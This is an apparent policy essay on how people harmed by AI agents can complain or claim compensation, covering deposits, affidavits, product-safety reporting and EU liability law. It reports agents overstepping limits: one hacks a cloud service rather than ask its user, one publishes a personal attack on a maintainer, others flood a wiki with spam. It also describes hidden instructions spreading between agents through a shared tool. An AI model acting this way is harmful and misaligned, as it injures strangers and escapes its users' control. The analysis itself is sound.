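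Suppose users file 1,000 claims and 100 are true. The system upholds about 64 of the true claims and about 60 of the 900 false ones, so just over half of the payouts go to people whose agent broke its promise. That share depends heavily on what fraction of the claims are true.

| True claims among 1,000 | True claims upheld | False claims upheld | Share of payouts that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
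| 500 | 318 | 34 | 90% |
| 100 | 64 | 60 | 51% |
| 10 | 6 | 66 | 9% |

If many more false claims came in, the claims the system upheld would go from mostly true to mostly false, even if its accuracy stayed the same. In the last row, an official who published the number of upheld claims as a measure of how badly agents behave would mostly be counting the system's errors.

The calculation assumes that filed claims resemble the benchmark runs, that the provider always produces its log, and that nobody adapts to the rules. The rates are also averages over very different tasks. With the rates from AgentDojo, where attackers hijack agents, the middle row would have 93 true and 74 false claims. With the rates from the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench, the row would have 18 true and 17 false claims, although the false-alarm rate there comes from a single mistake in 53 runs.

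### Setting a deposit

In the insurance system, a successful claimant gets the deposit back along with the payout, and an unsuccessful one loses it to the provider. If the chance of success is *p*, the payout is *P* and the deposit is *D*, a claim is worth filing on average when

*p × P > (1 − p) × D*.

If a successful claim pays 100, a false claim, which succeeds 6.7% of the time, brings in 6.70 on average but forfeits the deposit the other 93.3% of the time. It therefore loses money on average when the deposit is above about 7. A true claim succeeds 63.6% of the time, so it remains worthwhile until the deposit reaches about 175. A deposit of 20 or 50 would therefore seem to deter fraudsters without driving away honest claimants.

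This assumes that claimants care only about the average result, that the deposit is the only burden of filing, and that they know whether their claim is true. It also depends on the detection rate. In customer service, the system caught only 17.9% of violations. At that rate, filing a true claim stops being worthwhile when the deposit reaches about 22, so a deposit of 50 would drive away honest customers as well as fraudsters.

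The weakest assumption is that a fraudster's claims succeed at the average rate. Someone who noticed that the rule wrongly flags requested emails to unlisted addresses, as it did with the hotel details, could request one in every session and file a claim each time. Nearly all of these claims would succeed, so requiring a deposit would not make them unprofitable. If a user provoked a real violation, the claim would even count as true.

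A deposit may not deter someone who files false claims without trying to win them. At a deposit of 10, the 91 fakes from the loan example would cost at most 910, which is cheap for a campaign against a competitor. In the insurance system, the money would at least go to that competitor, which would gain about 2.60 from each false claim at the average error rate.

But false claims could also delay payouts to honest users. The system sets aside a payout for each open claim in the order of filing, so ten false claims would tie up a reserve that covers ten payouts. The next claimant would have to wait until the verifier rejects some of them or somebody adds money.

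### Comparing the filters

Deposits are one of several ways to reduce false reports, and each works better against some kinds than others.

| Filter | Honest mistakes | Fraud for money | Attacks on a rival | Mass filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Discourages people who are unsure | Works unless the fraudster can pick easy cases | Adds a cost the attacker may accept | Makes every extra report cost money |
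| Identity check | No effect | Makes bans stick | Makes it harder to use invented complainants | Exposes one person posing as many |
| Random sample of reports | Shows how common they are | Catches some | Can expose a campaign after an alarm | Can expose it quickly |
| Holding a report until others name the same party | Keeps back isolated mistakes | Little effect on people working together | Fails once the attacker has enough accounts | Fails for the same reason |

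Curl considered charging an entry fee and decided against it. Stenberg gave several reasons, including the difficulty of handling payments and refunds across borders. His strongest objection was that a fee would keep out some people with real flaws to report. That objection is even stronger for complaints by victims, because they didn't go looking for a problem and stand to gain no reward.

Curl's attempts to filter people without charging them mostly failed. According to LWN, the project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People it banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. Stenberg would now like a reporting system that limits how often an account can submit reports and sets a minimum account age.

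A stricter identity check would make bans more effective. The SEC can permanently exclude anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it excluded five people in its 2025 financial year. The ban is effective because the person can't easily return under another identity.

The FCC case shows that an identity check needs to contact the person named. Millions of the fake comments used a real person's name and address, so comparing them with a list of residents would have caught few of them. Writing to each person and waiting for a reply would have caught many more, including the comment from Langsam. The CFPB's new email and phone checks are stronger than comparing names with a list but weaker than writing to each person. They prove that somebody controls the phone, but a determined campaign can buy phones.

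Random checks seem to give the most benefit for the effort, at least for an administrator who wants a warning. In the loan example, the administrator could wait for the alarm, pick 20 of the group's 191 reports at random and phone the people who sent them. On average, nine or ten of the 20 would be fake, and the chance that none would be is less than one in 100,000. The administrator could then estimate that about half of the group's reports were fake and that its true share was close to 10%.

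Checking a sample works only if the check can tell a fake report from an honest one. If 91 real people have agreed to tell the same lie, they will repeat it when phoned. Anonymous reporters can't be phoned. Sampling also leaves the complaints outside the sample unchecked, so a body that decides individual complaints has to look at each one.

The remaining filter is an allegation escrow, which keeps an accusation sealed until a certain number of other people have accused the same party. Callisto, an American nonprofit, offers this to survivors of sexual assault. Survivors can record details that identify the person responsible, and Callisto contacts them to discuss their options only if another survivor names the same person. Researchers have designed a similar system, FACTS, for encrypted messaging. It counts complaints about a message without revealing it, and discloses the message and its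 original sender only after enough people have complained.

An escrow protects the accused because a single malicious or mistaken accusation never reaches anybody, and it protects people who are afraid to be the only accuser. It is weak against coordination, because an attacker who knows that the threshold is three needs only three accounts. It therefore still depends on some check that the accusers are different people.

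The threshold would also have to depend on the size of the accused. If a private person runs a single agent and three strangers independently name it, that is strong evidence. But a company such as OpenAI has so many users that three people will wrongly blame it for something every day. The threshold for a large provider would therefore have to be a rate, which requires the same population figures as the reporting test.

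A match requires people to name the same party, which is hard when agents post under thousands of names, as they did on DSEwiki. An escrow could instead automatically compare the text of the posts or the links in them, which might have connected DSEwiki with some of the 20 or more other sites. But the moderator's complaint of 2 June would have stayed sealed until the escrow found a match, while the agents went on posting. Shambaugh's complaint might never have been released, because he is the only person MJ Rathbun is known to have attacked in this way.

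## What a demand for proof costs honest complainants

Filters that stop false complaints also stop some honest ones. The honest people they turn away are hard to count because most leave no record. Chicago is an exception because, for years, the city let anyone report police misconduct by phone or online but dropped most cases unless someone then signed an affidavit. Its files show how many people started a complaint and never finished it.

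### Chicago's sworn affidavits

In 2004, Illinois began requiring an affidavit, a signed statement under oath that the complaint is true, for complaints against police officers. From the end of 2010, people in Chicago had to sign it in person at the complaint office. The accused officer did not have to answer questions until someone signed. If nobody signed, the office ended the investigation and nothing stayed on the officer's disciplinary record.

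In *Going the Extra Mile* (2020), the economist Bocar Ba studied complaints about incidents between January 2011 and July 2014. Only 46% of complainants signed. The figure was 52% for serious complaints, such as excessive force or an unlawful search, and 31% for complaints that officers had failed to help.

People may drop a complaint because they have calmed down or because they made it up. To separate these reasons from the effort of filing, Ba used the office's move of about five miles in December 2011. The trip became longer from some neighbourhoods and shorter from others, but everyone still had to swear the same oath. Ba compared signing rates in the same small police areas before and after the move, adjusting for citywide changes.

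An extra 3.6 miles reduced the chance of a signature by 8.6%, or about four signatures per 100 complaints. The reduction was 6.2% for serious complaints and 16.3% for complaints about a failure to help. Among Black complainants who said officers had failed to help them, the reduction was 40.3%, enough to lower an average of 25 signatures per 100 complaints to about 15. When Ba repeated the analysis with a made-up moving date, the effect was small and not statistically significant, so earlier trends probably don't explain the result.

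These figures measure the burden of making the journey, not of swearing the oath. They are approximate because Ba knew where each incident happened but not where the complainant lived.

Investigators upheld a larger share of complaints from farther away, as they would if the journey mainly put off people with weak cases, but the result was only marginally significant, and only in mostly Black areas. The group willing to give up the most pay to complain also had the smallest share of complaints upheld. Ba estimated that the median Black complainant would give up 3.9 hours' pay to complete a serious complaint, about twice as much as a white or Hispanic one. Yet investigators upheld 2.7% of signed serious complaints from Black people, 11.1% from Hispanic people and 30.4% from white people. Investigators may have treated these groups differently, so the percentages don't show whose complaints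 were true.

Distance may also have affected how officers behaved. Ba found no significant effect on the use of force across the city, but in mostly Hispanic areas an extra 2.4 miles was associated with 13.7% more reported uses of force. In mostly Black areas, greater distance was associated with more force and injuries during arrests. Officers may be rougher where complaints are less likely, but the evidence is weaker than for the finding about signatures, because testing several groups and outcomes makes chance results more likely.

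Ba also simulated a rule that would accept a signed statement without requiring the complainant to travel. In the simulation, investigations of serious complaints rose by about 5%, and investigations of failures to help rose by about 38%.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of the Affidavit Override in Disciplinary Investigations* (2020) examined 3,678 finalised cases from 2017 and 2018. Investigators had closed 2,290 of them (62.3%) because nobody, for whatever reason, had signed an affidavit.

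Some of these complainants had probably lost interest. Police sergeants told the inspectors that people sometimes "just want to vent". But other unsigned complaints were well founded. The US Justice Department found in 2017 that in most lawsuits where victims of police misconduct won large sums, the city had closed the matching complaint for lack of an affidavit. (Lawyers often advise clients not to give statements while a lawsuit is pending, so the journey and the oath were not always the reason.)

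Investigators could also proceed without an affidavit if they had objective evidence, such as video or location records, and the head of a second agency agreed. They upheld at least one allegation in 47.1% of these cases, compared with 11.6% of other completed cases. The comparison is uneven because the first group had supporting records from the start and went through an extra review. Still, it suggests that checking for good records is a better way to screen complaints than requiring an oath.

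The agencies requested this option only 98 times in almost 14 years. The inspectors reviewed 183 cases that had ended without an affidavit, and in 39 of them investigators had not looked properly for evidence. In one of those 39, a woman said that officers had failed to arrest her boyfriend for domestic battery. The file mentioned body-camera video, but the sergeant on the case never obtained it. The inspectors obtained the video, and it supported her complaint.

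Illinois dropped the affidavit requirement in 2021. Chicago still needs an affidavit for complaints against sergeants, lieutenants and captains because of their union contracts, according to COPA's *General FAQs*. (COPA is the city's current complaint office.)

### What carries over to AI agents

A modest burden after the first contact probably loses complaints about AI agents too, especially those that seem minor to the person making them. The percentages from Chicago don't apply, because filling in an online form doesn't require travelling across a city. Losing these complaints matters for a warning system because early signs of a large problem can seem minor, as on 2 June, when the DSEwiki moderator had only what looked like spam.

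Requiring technical proof could prevent far more complaints than requiring an affidavit. Anyone who reached the office in Chicago could sign an affidavit, but most people harmed by an AI agent can't get its execution trace or signed checkpoints. The woman in the body-camera case was in a similar position because the police held the video that supported her.

Deposits cause a different problem because some users can't afford to lose one, even when the risk is worth taking on average. A user with a true claim would lose the deposit about 36% of the time at the detection rate Hua and colleagues measured. Someone with $30 to last the week can't risk $20 on those odds, even if someone with savings could.

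Technical forms favour people who know how to fill them in. If the recipient deals with the most complete reports first, the woman who received 46 unwanted messages will wait behind experts whom the agent never contacted.

### Checking after filing: SaferProducts.gov

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) takes a different approach to reports about dangerous products. Since March 2011 it has published them on SaferProducts.gov without first establishing that they are true. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011), an audit for Congress, describes the process:

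1. The sender describes the product, the harm or risk and the approximate date, and names the maker. They also give their contact details, state that the report is true and agree to publication. They don't need a serial number or first-hand knowledge.
2. The commission checks that the report is complete and covers a product it regulates. It then sends the report to the maker, within five business days if practicable.
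3. The maker can comment, ask the commission to remove confidential business information, or dispute the report as materially inaccurate. In a dispute, the maker has the burden of proof.
4. The commission publishes the report within ten business days of sending it to the maker. Under a law from August 2011, it can take five more if the maker disputes the report or if the report lacks a model or serial number.
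5. If the deadline arrives before the commission has decided a dispute, it publishes the report anyway. It then has seven business days after its decision to make any correction, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

GAO counted 5,464 reports in the first four months. Of these, 2,084 met the requirements and the commission had published 1,847. Makers had filed 223 disputes, equal to about 11% of the reports that met the requirements. The commission accepted 149 disputes in full and 18 in part, and rejected 43.

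In 119 of the 149 disputes that the commission accepted in full, the report had named the wrong maker. The accused company can easily correct this kind of mistake, and demanding proof from the sender would be a clumsy way to prevent it. Reports about agents would probably name the wrong maker more often, since a toaster usually has a brand name on it and an agent's post may not.

Makers wanted the commission to require model or serial numbers. The commission replied that some people don't have them and that requiring them would reduce the number of reports. Even without a requirement, 72% of the published reports included a number that helped to identify the product. Others entered what they could, including one person who wrote "cookie sheet, nonstick" in the model field. The optional field therefore collected most of the information the makers wanted without excluding people who didn't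 have a number.

The site's first step would still be hard for victims of AI agents, because it requires the maker's name. Under the regulation, as posted on Counsel Stack, the commission keeps a report for internal use if it can't identify or locate the maker. The DSEwiki moderator would have had to guess from the user names that the maker was OpenAI. The operators of a similar site for agents would need to accept "unknown" as an answer and do some of the tracing themselves.

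### Retaliation and anonymity

Identity checks can deter people who fear the accused. In Chicago, a mayoral task force concluded in 2016 that the affidavit rule and the obstacles to investigating anonymous complaints discouraged people from reporting misconduct. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2758* (2016) shows that, under the old law, unsupported complaints containing false material information were also referred to the state's attorney. An honest person who was unsure of a detail might well have worried about referral.

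The 2021 reform allowed anonymous complaints and ended a rule that officers under investigation be told complainants' names in advance, according to the Civic Federation's *Summary of Provisions in Illinois House Bill 3653*. COPA also forbids officers to retaliate against complainants. That ban can be enforced to some extent because the city knows who its officers are, but a similar rule would do little to deter the anonymous operator of an AI agent.

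The Shambaugh case suggests what retaliation by an agent could look like. The agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on Shambaugh after he merely closed its code proposal. An operator who received a complaint with the sender's name and address could give both to an agent that writes and publishes around the clock, and whistleblower laws would not protect the sender.

SaferProducts.gov offers a useful compromise. The commission knows who sent each report, so it can ask questions and spot repeat senders, but it gives the maker the sender's contact details only if the sender consents. Senders of 83% of the published reports agreed, and people who refuse can still complain.

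Anonymity protects people only if the complaint itself doesn't identify them. Shambaugh could hardly have complained anonymously about a post with his name in it. Full anonymity also makes it harder to ask the complainant for missing details or tell them the result, and a complaints body can't pay compensation to someone it can't identify.

### The reply from supporters of strict proof

An unproven public accusation may do lasting harm, which is one reason to require proof before a complaint goes forward. Makers told GAO that publishing reports before the commission had settled disputes over them could damage their reputations. A later correction won't reach everyone who read the original report. The danger is greater when the accused is a private person running one agent, because strangers may start the kind of witch hunt Shambaugh feared.

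Weak reports can also delay strong ones. In the sample from 2017 and 2018, Chicago's agencies had completed 1,215 investigations. Fully investigating the 2,290 complaints without affidavits as well would have meant almost three times as many investigations. If the agencies hadn't added staff, a person with video of a beating might have waited behind people who no longer cared about their complaints. Curl's pause in July similarly delayed good reports.

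These arguments are strong against publishing every complaint or investigating each one in full, but much weaker against accepting a complaint and saving the evidence, which takes few resources and doesn't publicly accuse anyone.

### A tiered intake

A complaint body could therefore ask for more proof as the consequences for the accused become more serious. The scheme below combines parts from different systems, which have not been tested together on complaints about AI agents.

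| Stage | What the complainant needs | What happens | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Any account, with or without a name | The body gives the complaint a reference number | COPA gives every complaint a log number |
| Record | Any messages, links or screenshots they have | The body saves a timestamped copy at once and hashes it | Hashes and timestamps are in use elsewhere, including in the agent insurance prototype |
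| Preserve | A rough time and place | Companies that may be responsible must keep the matching logs | The prototype penalises providers that lose a log, but only protects registered users |
| Answer | Nothing more | The company confirms, disputes or explains | SaferProducts.gov and the CFPB |
| Publish or pay | Proof, which can come from the company's logs | The body names the company or awards compensation | Chicago's investigators could use records instead of an oath; the prototype pays claims from logs |

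If such a body had existed on 2 June, the DSEwiki moderator could have sent it a link to the wiki's edit history and a sentence about spam. The body would have saved the history that day. It would then have told OpenAI and Microsoft to keep any logs of visits to DSEwiki since 24 May, choosing OpenAI because of the user names and Microsoft because of the network addresses. The moderator would not have had to decide which company was responsible.

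OpenAI could then have searched its logs and stopped the agents. If OpenAI had denied responsibility, the body could have asked an independent examiner to compare the logs with the edit history. The body would have named OpenAI in public or considered paying the moderator for lost evenings only after that comparison. Payment would also have required evidence of the hours, which the moderator could have supplied.

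The deadlines at SaferProducts.gov would be too slow for the early stages. If the body had taken five business days to contact OpenAI and ten more to publish, the public would have heard about the complaint on 23 June, the day after the edits stopped. The body should send the notice to keep logs on the day the complaint arrives, even if publication takes longer.

Keeping logs can compromise privacy, because they may contain private information about users who did nothing wrong. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need records of agents' actions and of changes to their tasks or permissions, but note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies use pseudonyms. Each notice should therefore cover a particular website or account for a short period, and expire if the complaint isn't pursued. The company would hold the logs until the body had a reason to see them.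 Without these limits, someone could use false complaints to make companies store data about a rival or a former partner.

Requiring proof before publication is stricter than the rule at SaferProducts.gov, and it would delay warnings. The body could reduce the delay by publishing counts and descriptions of complaints without naming a company. A notice such as "Forty site owners report agents creating thousands of pages" would have been useful to the moderator in June.

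Chicago already had some of these stages. People could start a complaint easily, and investigators could use records if nobody signed an affidavit. But using records was optional and investigators often didn't look for them, so cases still depended on the complainant making the journey to sign. A body for agent complaints should automatically send companies notices to keep their logs, and a company that loses them after receiving a notice should not be able to defeat a compensation claim because the logs are missing.

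The scheme would work less well against an unidentified operator like MJ Rathbun's. GitHub could have kept the account's records, and the model companies could have kept any text they had processed. But the body would not have known where to send the operator a notice to keep the full trace. Even if it had asked GitHub to forward one to the account, an operator who deleted the trace would have faced no penalty unless someone identified them.

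## Whether complaints bring correction or compensation, compared with lawsuits

Saving the evidence and contacting the right company achieves little if the company can ignore the complaint. Sceptics argue that a complaint with no legal force can even do harm. The victim may spend hours collecting screenshots, only for the company to send a polite reply before the deadline and the regulator to close the case. The company can then advertise its response rate. They say the law should instead make whoever is responsible pay for the damage, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the next incident whether or not anyone complains.

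As sceptics point out, a complaint can get a reply without bringing correction or compensation. But lawsuits deserve the same scrutiny, because they also take time and effort, and many fail.

### What CFPB complaints achieve

Companies must respond to complaints that the CFPB, the US consumer finance agency, forwards to them, but they don't have to give the consumer anything. In January 2022 the CFPB published figures on Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three largest US credit bureaus, which then accounted for more than half of its complaints. They reported giving relief, such as a corrected credit report, in less than 2% of the 2021 complaints the CFPB examined, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The CFPB also found that they often gave no substantive answer when they suspected that a third party had sent the complaint. Credit bureaus may be worse than other companies, but the figures show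 that relief can almost disappear even when the duty to respond doesn't change.

Complaints could still help by leading to enforcement. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that insights from the CFPB's complaint database have triggered. They blame the bureau's focus on individual cases, since academics who analysed the complaints together did find worrying patterns. Their claim is hard to check because agencies seldom announce which complaints led them to open an investigation. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, alleging that it conducted sham investigations of disputed credit report errors. The bureau's 2022 report had covered much the same problem, so complaints may well have contributed to the lawsuit, but the timing doesn't prove it.

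An agency can also reduce enforcement while complaints increase. In February 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB dropped a lawsuit that accused Capital One of misleading savers about interest rates. It dropped several other cases that year, while complaints doubled.

### Data protection complaints in the EU

Complaints have more legal force under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Anyone who believes an organisation has misused their personal data can complain to a national authority, which can order the organisation to correct or delete the data and can fine it. If the authority doesn't report on the complaint's progress within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court.

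The Austrian privacy group noyb, which files many complaints with data protection authorities, calculated in January 2025 that only about 1.3% of the authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That figure understates what complaints achieve, because an authority can also settle a case by getting the data deleted.

Cases can also take years. In May 2018 noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising, and the Irish authority announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023. The people noyb had complained for received none of that money, because a data protection authority can't award compensation and people have to sue to get it.

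In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited the authorities' power to turn away people who complain often. The Austrian authority had rejected a man's complaint as "excessive" after he sent 77 similar ones in about 20 months. The court ruled that the number of complaints alone was not enough, and that an authority must show an abusive intention before it can refuse a complaint or charge a reasonable fee. This protects people with many real grievances, but authorities have to spend time looking into a frequent complainant's motives before they can do either.

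The GDPR would help a person whose address an agent had published, but it would do little for the DSEwiki moderator, whose main complaint was thousands of unwanted pages.

### Complaints about a Dutch welfare tool

A complaint can succeed for one person without fixing the fault that caused it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dutch municipality whose caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola, which is not an AI agent, applies written legal rules to an applicant's details, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

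The municipality passes each complaint to the caseworker responsible for that person's case. It did not measure errors in its own assessment of Avola, describing them as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues conclude that the municipality may handle complaints one at a time and never analyse them together, in which case nobody would ask the developer to correct a recurring error. They inferred this from documents and work with eight participants, and did not observe it.

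Suppose Avola relies on an outdated record and wrongly recommends refusing ten applicants. If all ten complain and their caseworkers correct the decisions, every complaint has succeeded, but Avola will make the same mistake with the eleventh applicant. The applicants least likely to complain would be the worst off.

A lawsuit against the developer might force a repair, but applicants would need evidence of wrongdoing. The city's public register lists "Yes" beside each of the two risk assessments of Avola but gives no findings. The same lack of information therefore hinders lawsuits, the remedy the sceptics prefer.

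### Who could be liable to a stranger

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines a hypothetical case discussed with more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. Alice asks her AI assistant to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The assistant needs her details from a document on a cloud service, which is down for maintenance. It hacks into the service rather than wait for Alice, who is asleep. The hack causes a longer outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

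In a negligence claim, the victims would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and caused a loss of a foreseeable type. Each possible defendant has an answer:

- Alice had told the assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive, which may be all that the law can expect of a non-technical user.
- The company that built the assistant could have tested it more thoroughly, but a court might hesitate to find that it owed a duty to everyone on the internet.
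- The model's developer could have trained it to avoid illegal acts, but had little control over how others would use it.
- The maker of the browser tool supplied a product that worked correctly.
- The cloud service had taken the security measures that are standard in its industry.

Everyone may therefore have taken reasonable care, leaving the victims to bear the loss. Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases, but they expected claimants to have serious trouble proving what had gone wrong. The assistant's written reasoning might help, since it shows that the assistant knew it should ask Alice, but such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted.

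An AI agent's unpredictability doesn't necessarily protect the company running it from a negligence claim, because the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it never imagined that the agent would steal from other people's accounts. Foreseeability is harder to prove when a booking assistant's hacking leads to identity theft, because few people would expect a booking assistant to cause that type of harm.

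Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. One version the group discussed would make a single company pay first and then recover shares from the others. Some in the group objected that this could expose companies to unlimited claims and would treat careful developers the same as careless ones. Others replied that careful developers also release agents they know are unpredictable. Strict liability seems fairer for harm to strangers, since they get no benefit from the agent and have no say in its safeguards. But an insurer would probably want the liability capped.

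Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests how courts could divide responsibility using existing American law. A client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao compares a user who gives an agent a broad goal to such a client, and would often move liability to the developer or deployer that let the agent take risky steps without confirmation. An injured stranger can sue a human contractor but not an AI agent, so the comparison works only if there is a company behind the agent to sue instead.

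Yao applies this approach to the Shambaugh case. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer could be primarily liable if the system allowed the agent to publish damaging claims without review. But the operator was also the deployer, and is still unidentified. California's AB 316, which Yao cites, stops defendants from escaping liability merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but a plaintiff must still identify the defendant.

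A lawsuit can sometimes help identify the person behind an account. In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order GitHub to hand over the account's registration details, though these might have led only to a disposable email address. No voluntary complaint channel can compel such disclosure.

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so the caps in AI companies' terms, such as twelve months of fees, limit what customers can claim but not what strangers can. Customers are often worse off. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear losses caused by their AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). IMDA warns that a disclaimer might still influence whether a court finds a duty of care, so it could affect strangers indirectly.

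### When several agents cause the harm

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack could spread through a shared tool. An attacker alters a popular online service that supplies agents with information such as market data. The service keeps returning correct data but adds hidden instructions. Some agents follow these instructions, and others include them in summaries they pass to agents at other companies. Within hours the instructions could be running at dozens of organisations that have never dealt with one another.

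A victim would see only the last agent in the chain. Its deployer could blame the company that sent the summary. That company could blame the service, which could in turn blame an unknown attacker. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat anything from an outside tool as untrusted. If courts adopted that as the standard, the victim could sue the last deployer and leave it to pursue the others.

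Even counting the parties may be difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Ten agents that seem to have harmed someone independently could therefore have the same owner. Reid and colleagues also point out that no central body issues identities when people run agents on their own computers.

AI agents can cause harm even when none of them malfunctions. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off the market within minutes. They also give the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement. If petrol costs an extra three cents a litre,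 a driver who buys 1,000 litres a year loses €30. No driver would sue over that, and none could say which algorithm was at fault. Complaints about high prices wouldn't identify the algorithm either, but enough of them could prompt a competition authority to compare the stations' price data.

Company reporting may not fill this gap. In January 2026 Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious AI incidents for assuming that each incident is caused by a single system. The draft also provided no structured way for outsiders to report incidents.

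### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The main change in European law is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, and it now covers software. The recitals in the pre-publication text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), confirm that this includes AI systems used over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service from that date.

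Its rules on evidence address the problem that the company usually holds the logs:

1. The injured person sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At their request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
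4. If the company does disclose it but the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, for example because it is so technical, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both. The claimant first has to show that what the court is to presume is likely.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The third step resembles verifiable agent insurance, where a provider that can't produce its trace has to pay. But the presumption covers only the defect. The claimant still has to prove the damage and show that the product was the company's, so the rule would have helped the DSEwiki moderator only after some evidence had pointed to OpenAI.

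Other provisions also favour victims. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A company can't reduce what it owes by showing that someone else's agent contributed, and no contract can limit its liability to the injured person. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can pursue its importer or authorised representative.

The directive is much less generous about what counts as damage. The table applies its list to harms that an agent might cause.

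| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
| Loss of family photos | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Loss of files used partly for work | No |
| Leaked personal data | No, although data protection law may apply |
| Money lost without any damage to a person, property or data | No |
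| Damage to a reputation | No |
| Discrimination | No |

Most of the harms in the best-known agent incidents are in the lower half of the table. A person in Shambaugh's position would have a claim only if the post had caused something like diagnosed depression. The directive also excludes free, open-source software that people supply outside a business, which might protect the makers of software like OpenClaw. The identity theft victims in the Singapore case would have to rely on other laws.

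The DSEwiki moderator would have little more success under the directive, even if the same thing happened next year. The agents did damage data, but the wiki serves programmers, and the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. The edit history also allowed the pages to be restored for free, so there may have been no financial loss. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's tests would count as putting a product into service, which the directive defines as the first use of a product in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenAI could argue that testing an unreleased agent in California doesn't qualify.

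Austria, the wiki's home country, is also late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent parliament a bill. Until Austria passes a new law, claimants there may have to use the old one, because a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Such a law would address one of the gaps that DSEwiki exposed, but the moderator would still need a law that compensates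 people for their time.

### Three routes for two kinds of loss

Suppose an agent working for another traveller cancels a woman's hotel booking, and she pays €300 more for a replacement. In a second case, an agent with access to a shared folder deletes her family photos, and a specialist charges €300 to recover them. In a third, an agent publishes a false accusation that she stole from an employer.

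| Loss | Complaint | Lawsuit | Automatic payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 for another hotel | Cheap to try, but the company can refuse | The directive doesn't apply, so she would probably have to prove fault | Could work if a rule forbids cancelling other people's bookings |
| €300 to recover photos | The same | The directive could apply if a defective product caused the loss | Could work, but the fixed amount may not match her loss |
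| A damaged reputation | Could get the post corrected or deleted quickly | Could bring damages and a court order, but slowly | Unsuitable, because a fixed rule can't judge whether a post is defamatory |

Legal costs can make even a good claim for €300 a bad bet. In much of Europe the loser pays most of the winner's costs. If losing would cost the woman €800 and winning would bring her €300, the case is worth bringing on average only when

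*p × 300 > (1 − p) × 800*,

where *p* is her chance of winning. She would need a chance of more than 73%. With €30,000 at stake and €10,000 in costs, 25% would be enough. Small-claims procedures lower the costs, but she would still need to name a defendant. Austria's old product liability law also makes claimants bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. Januschewsky notes that the new rules abolish this, which matters a great deal for a claim of €300.

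An automatic payout would suit small losses best because nobody has to argue about fault. But the existing prototype pays only an agent's registered user, so the money might go to the traveller whose agent cancelled the booking instead of to the woman.

Speed matters most for protecting her reputation, because an employer could read the accusation tomorrow and a court might take two years to award her damages. So a complaint is the better first step if it reaches someone who can remove the post. If that person refuses, only a court can force them to remove it or pay her.

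Complaints are a poor way to get compensation from an unwilling company, as the sceptics say. But relying on liability alone would leave many strangers with nothing, because their losses are too small to sue over or fall outside the law, or because they can't find a defendant.

### Using a complaint in court

Someone who complains and later sues may want to use the complaint as evidence. By itself, the complaint is weak proof of what the agent did because it is only the complainant's own account. In the United States, the hearsay rule usually prevents a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that its contents are true. Courts in many European countries are freer to consider the complaint, but they may still give it little weight.

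A dated complaint shows that the company had been warned, which matters if the agent went on to do more damage. If a company had already received forty complaints about its agents cancelling strangers' bookings, it would be hard for it to argue that nobody could have foreseen another cancellation. Those complaints wouldn't all have to be accurate, although the company could argue that vague or false ones gave it no useful warning.

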